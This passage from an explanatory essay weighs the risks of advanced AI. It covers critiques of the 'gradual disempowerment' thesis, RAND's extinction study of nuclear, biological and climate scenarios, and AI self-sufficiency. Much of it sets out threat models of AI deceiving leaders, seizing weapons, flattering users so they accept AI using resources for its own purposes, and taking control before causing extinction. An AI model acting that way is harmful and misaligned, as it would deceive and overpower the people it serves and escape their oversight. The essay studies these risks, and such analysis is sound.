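Jedlička overstates the case a little. Kasirzadeh's diagram includes temporary recoveries, and she writes that society's ability to correct itself weakens, which implies that the ability exists. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest, and argue that a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could prevent it. Jedlička's own examples are mixed, since he admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting success. He also doesn't conclude that resistance will keep people safe, because he thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

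*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough, raises a different objection, that some people would still be in charge even if nobody could earn a wage. Somebody would own the companies, land and machines and receive the income, which governments could tax. The result might be extreme inequality. But presidents and chief executives would have strong reasons to keep control, and AI that was honest and did what they wanted would warn them if they were losing it. The author guesses that *all* humans losing power, even though alignment is solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

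Readers made similar points in the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong. One of the paper's authors told a reader that serious disempowerment was possible even if none of the reader's hopeful assumptions about the world completely failed, and that the assumption about AI rights mattered most. The reader still had doubts and asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, that ends with AIs in power, pursuing values no human endorses, while the remaining people starve. The reader also asked how the shareholders had lost their purchasing power. AI rights might be part of the answer, though not yet a full story, because machines that could legally own property would not have to pass their income on to anyone.

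The critic's own notes come closer to describing this kind of harm. In their scenario, about 20 leading companies compete for customers, who prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People gradually adopt beliefs that justify letting AI use resources for its own purposes. Those who object use AI less, so they fall behind and have less influence each year. The scenario depends on AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. The critic doubts that this state would last, because people would set millions of very capable AI systems to work on fixing the misalignment.

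*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* argues that critics keep moving the problem somewhere else. They say the state will share out the wealth, and when asked what will keep the state honest, they say democracy or culture. Yet the state, democracy and culture all rely on people being useful, so they could weaken together. This is a fair reply to anyone who looks at only one of them. However, it shows that these safeguards might fail, not that they will, because voters could write protections into law while they still have jobs and influence.

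The strongest reason for optimism may be that the process is slow. The critic's notes suggest that people could study the problem as it developed and respond with the help of better AI, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no time. Duvenaud agrees that good advice from AI is the biggest reason for hope, but he adds that people sometimes see a war coming and still fail to prevent it, and that governments might not let citizens have AI that helps them organise a protest. His co-author argues that if we leave the problem to future AI, a company or government will build that AI, and weaker systems will already have changed how such institutions work. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, because governments have responded slowly despite decades of warning.

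If the critics are right that power would end up with a few people, it matters very little to everyone else whether humans are still in control. Rule by a small group that nobody could ever remove would also meet the usual definition of an existential catastrophe. So although the critics have good reason to think that Kulveit and colleagues exaggerate the chance of *everyone* losing power, this is not much of a reason to worry less.

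### How anyone could tell

No study has tested any of the three accounts from beginning to end. Gradual disempowerment does not even have an agreed definition to test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers still need a formal framework that defines it, even for military systems alone. The paper suggests that repeated measurements might reveal gradual disempowerment before its worst effects occur.

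Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, the share of the economy that goes to AI (counted separately from wages and other capital), the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. They would also track how much popular writing and video machines produce, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand.

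These figures would measure how much machines do, not how much influence people have lost. AI might write half of all news articles while human editors still decide what to publish. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this and list the difference between helping people and displacing them among the questions research has to answer. To show that harm is accumulating, researchers would need evidence that an effect grows, spreads from one area to another, and does not simply reverse. The table gives one possible test for each account.

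| Account | What to compare | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a risk factor | Similar regions that got a new AI-driven news feed at different times | Trust falls after the feed arrives, and fewer people follow health advice in the next outbreak |
| Accumulative risk | Recovery from similar power cuts or cyberattacks, in places that use AI a lot and places that use it little | As AI use grows, shocks of the same size do more damage and take longer to repair |
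| Gradual disempowerment | The share of income that goes to wages, and how often government policy follows what voters want | Wages shrink as AI's share grows, and governments then pay less attention to voters |

Each test could mislead because trust might fall after a scandal, and wages might shrink because of trade or weaker unions, so researchers would need many years of data from several countries. If heavily automated hospitals and power grids kept recovering from shocks faster than others, that would be evidence against the claim that AI makes society more fragile, at least for shocks of the size that had occurred.

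Some data collection has to start before anyone knows whether there is a problem. Wages have stayed at about 60 per cent of the American economy for more than a century, so economists would notice a lasting fall. No comparable record exists of how many important company decisions AI makes, and if nobody collects the figures now, they will be very hard to reconstruct in 2036.

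## Whether harm without general intelligence could end humanity

An AI with limited abilities might help kill an enormous number of people, but killing everyone is much harder. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of the world's population would still leave about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. They would be scattered across every inhabited continent, and some would already know how to live without electricity or imported food.

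Evidence of a terrible disaster is therefore not yet evidence of extinction. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out, global disruption does not imply that civilisation will collapse, and collapse does not imply that humanity will die out. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody stopped the disaster and why no group of survivors managed to adapt. They express the gap as a product:

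chance of a disaster that humanity never recovers from = chance of the disaster × chance of no recovery if it happens.

A limited AI might greatly raise the chance of a disaster from which humanity would very likely recover. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that specialised AI can be dangerous, but say this does not show that current or moderately capable systems could cause a permanent catastrophe.

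### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical about AI doom, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count billions of deaths or the collapse of society as extinction.

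RAND researchers examined three dangers that many people already consider existential, beginning with nuclear war. Nine countries together have more than 12,000 warheads. Even an AI that could launch them all could not hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. If the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would still produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways the researchers thought AI might lead to nuclear war: a government could give AI a part in launch decisions, AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false data, or it could seize control of the weapons. The researchers found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction.

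Engineered disease was harder to dismiss. The team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone, and that AI could help to spread it worldwide quickly. Killing 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the attacker would have to reach them another way. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but did not rule it out.

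The third danger was deliberate climate change. Ordinary global warming would not end humanity, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The study called this a true extinction threat that might disprove its hypothesis, although it was unclear what AI would contribute. Somebody would have to run a huge chemical industry while hiding its purpose from international monitors.

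These results differ largely because distance protects people from some dangers and not from others. A bomb destroys one area and a disease has to reach its victims, but extreme heat would affect even the most remote island. Critch and Krueger argued similarly that humans are fragile. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already operate under the sea and on Mars. If conditions across the whole planet moved outside the range that people can tolerate, being numerous and widely spread would not protect them.

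An attacker could also combine methods. According to the study, a disease would not have to be more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. A small population without modern industry would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, though people lived in small groups with simple tools for most of human history.

The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an advanced AI would have no reason to restrict itself to these three methods. This is a fair criticism of the study as a guide to superintelligence, which might invent a weapon nobody has thought of. It matters much less for limited AI that cannot do original science, because such a system would have to rely on dangers people already understand. The three scenarios are therefore a reasonable test of what it could do.

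### What a human user could supply

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all of four things to cause extinction. The table lists them, with a rough judgement of whether a limited AI or its human user could provide each one.

| Requirement | Limited AI | Human user |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Needs no aim of its own if a person directs it | Possible, but very few people want everyone dead |
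| Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | Possible if somebody connects it to them | Possible for a government or a very large company |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to avoid detection | Partly, since chatbots can already write persuasively | Possible, though large projects are hard to keep secret |
| The ability to continue without human maintainers | No | People could continue the attack themselves for as long as they survived |

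A human user could therefore make up for much of what a limited AI lacks. The Observatory quotes a concession in the study that various human actors could plausibly carry out an attack with a new pathogen in future. A plan can also combine the skills of several people and narrow programs, so no single person or program has to understand all of it.

However, people who want to cause mass death usually expect somebody to survive. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, believed its followers would live through a coming apocalypse. A government that started a biological war would presumably try to protect its own population. Attackers like these might kill billions, but they would not be trying to kill everyone. RAND's study found extinction implausible in all three scenarios unless someone was deliberately trying to cause it, so a human accomplice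 with a more ordinary motive would not make it plausible.

Existing weapons can supply the destructive power that an AI lacks. If AI undermined nuclear deterrence by exposing hidden missiles and submarines, a country might be tempted to strike first, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The AI would not have to design anything or have goals of its own. But if RAND's team is right about the limits of nuclear weapons, many people would probably survive the catastrophe.

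### Whether AI could outlast its maintainers

An AI that acted for itself would also need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people currently provide. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares opinions about AI risk, one speaker expects AI to become superintelligent before it can sustain itself. The speaker argues that if it then brought down civilisation, it would die out and some humans would survive.

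*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a related result with a mathematical model. In the model, AI systems sometimes fail together, and people restore them. If harmful AI reduces the human population, fewer people are available to restore it, so AI becomes rarer and does less harm. Under the model's assumptions, AI that cannot restore itself never drives the number of humans to zero, but this protection is lost once AI can restore itself.

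The model describes two populations that affect each other over time, so it offers little reassurance about a single irreversible act. A virus, for example, would keep spreading after the computers that helped design it lost power. Dependence on people would not deter an AI that had no goal of surviving, or one that was following a human's instructions. That dependence is a better reason to doubt that a long campaign to hunt down isolated survivors could be sustained, because somebody or something would have to keep running it after society collapsed.

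Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks that an AI would have to become self-sufficient before it could kill everyone without destroying itself. She defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems, robots, factories and power stations that could together keep copying themselves if every human suddenly died. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, build data centres and repair whatever broke. To continue growing, they would eventually have to make scientific discoveries beyond any that humans have made. In January 2026, Cotra wrote that AI clearly lacked the very broad and extreme abilities this would take.

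People disagree about how long AI will need humans. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gave a median of 50 years and less than a 10 per cent chance within 20. They disagree partly about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots mainly need better software, while Lee thinks the robots break down too often and have much worse hands than humans. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if every worker in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production.

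Self-sufficiency is in some ways a higher standard than human-level AI. A system could match people at every desk task and still depend on them to repair power lines. Even a system with all the necessary abilities would not be self-sufficient until someone gave it enough machines. If Cotra is right that an AI acting for itself needs self-sufficiency, the sceptic's claim about limited AI is fairly strong for this kind of extinction.

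A less demanding possibility is that some people remain alive and do the work. Lee thinks an AI could run a society through people who wore cameras and took instructions through earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks the AI would need tens of millions of these workers, and hopes people would refuse. Robots could reduce the number needed. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that a software update might be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI.

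### Taking control before killing anyone

The Observatory's main objection is that RAND's team looked for ways to kill everyone directly, although conquerors seldom need to. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of nine million, after which the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction, and could make people build the weapons or kill one another.

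This shows that a study of sudden mass killing can miss a slower route to extinction. But the bombing worked because a powerful army had already invaded and could occupy the country. A lasting takeover of the whole world would require a wide range of skills, so the objection gives good reason to worry about fairly general systems but much less reason to expect extinction from a narrow program.

Permanent oppression would also be an existential catastrophe. It is easier to imagine limited AI causing this than extinction, because a government that used AI for surveillance would not have to kill everyone to stay in power. Still, many repressive governments have looked secure and then fallen, so anyone who predicts a permanent one has to explain why it would never lose power. RAND's study considered only extinction, so it cannot settle that question.

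### Enormous but perhaps not existential

Someone can consistently think that AI could be extremely dangerous without expecting it to end humanity. Gary Marcus took roughly this position in a June 2023 interview published in the Taipei Times. He had signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but did not sign a later statement about the risk of extinction. He said that people were building systems they could not control very well, which posed many risks that were "maybe not literally existential". In one of his examples, somebody uses AI to manipulate financial markets, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the dispute escalates into nuclear war. When asked whether the danger extended to extinction, he was unsure.

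Critch and Krueger were more worried about extinction, but they thought the AI of 2020 was too limited in what it could do and where it was used to pose an existential risk. They also thought a future AI could cause extinction without reaching human level. These views are compatible because the necessary abilities might be well below human level in most areas and still far beyond any system of 2020.

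AI has become much more capable since then, so their judgement is not evidence that today's systems are safe. But most of the evidence about weapons concerns AI helping with particular steps, and nobody has shown that a current system could supply everything on RAND's list. A human user could supply some of those things, which makes a very large disaster easier to imagine than one with no survivors.

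### How much worse extinction is

Whether this difference should affect someone's priorities depends partly on their values. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the war without survivors would also prevent all the generations that might have followed.

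Suppose a government can work on only one of two risks. A specialised biology model might help someone cause a pandemic, or a general system might take over and kill everyone. Suppose also, using an invented figure, that the pandemic would have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing human extinction if it happened.

| | Pandemic | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 2% | 0.1% |
| Typical number of deaths if it does | 800 million | 8 billion |
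| Expected deaths | About 16 million | 8 million |
| Chance of human extinction | 0.002% | 0.1% |

Someone who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible among people now alive should be about twice as worried about the pandemic as about the takeover, while someone who cares mainly about extinction should be 50 times as worried about the takeover. People who care about both have to decide how much worse extinction is than the deaths it involves. In this example, the takeover matters more if they think extinction is more than about twice as bad as 8 billion deaths by themselves.

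The comparison also depends on the chance of recovery. If the pandemic had a one-in-20 chance of leaving no survivors, it would carry the same 0.1 per cent risk of extinction as the takeover, and would be worse on either set of values. RAND's question about whether a disease could reach isolated communities therefore matters a lot to people who give special weight to extinction. If a disease almost certainly could not reach them, people with this view have more reason to concentrate on general systems, although a cheap and effective way to prevent pandemics might still be a better use of their money.

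Some measures reduce both kinds of harm. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, which would help whether or not AI was involved. He opposes halting AI development to avoid an uncertain risk of extinction, because people value the benefits AI may bring. But he considers AI safety research worthwhile even for those who reject the extinction argument, since the same precautions can prevent smaller harms that are more certain to occur.
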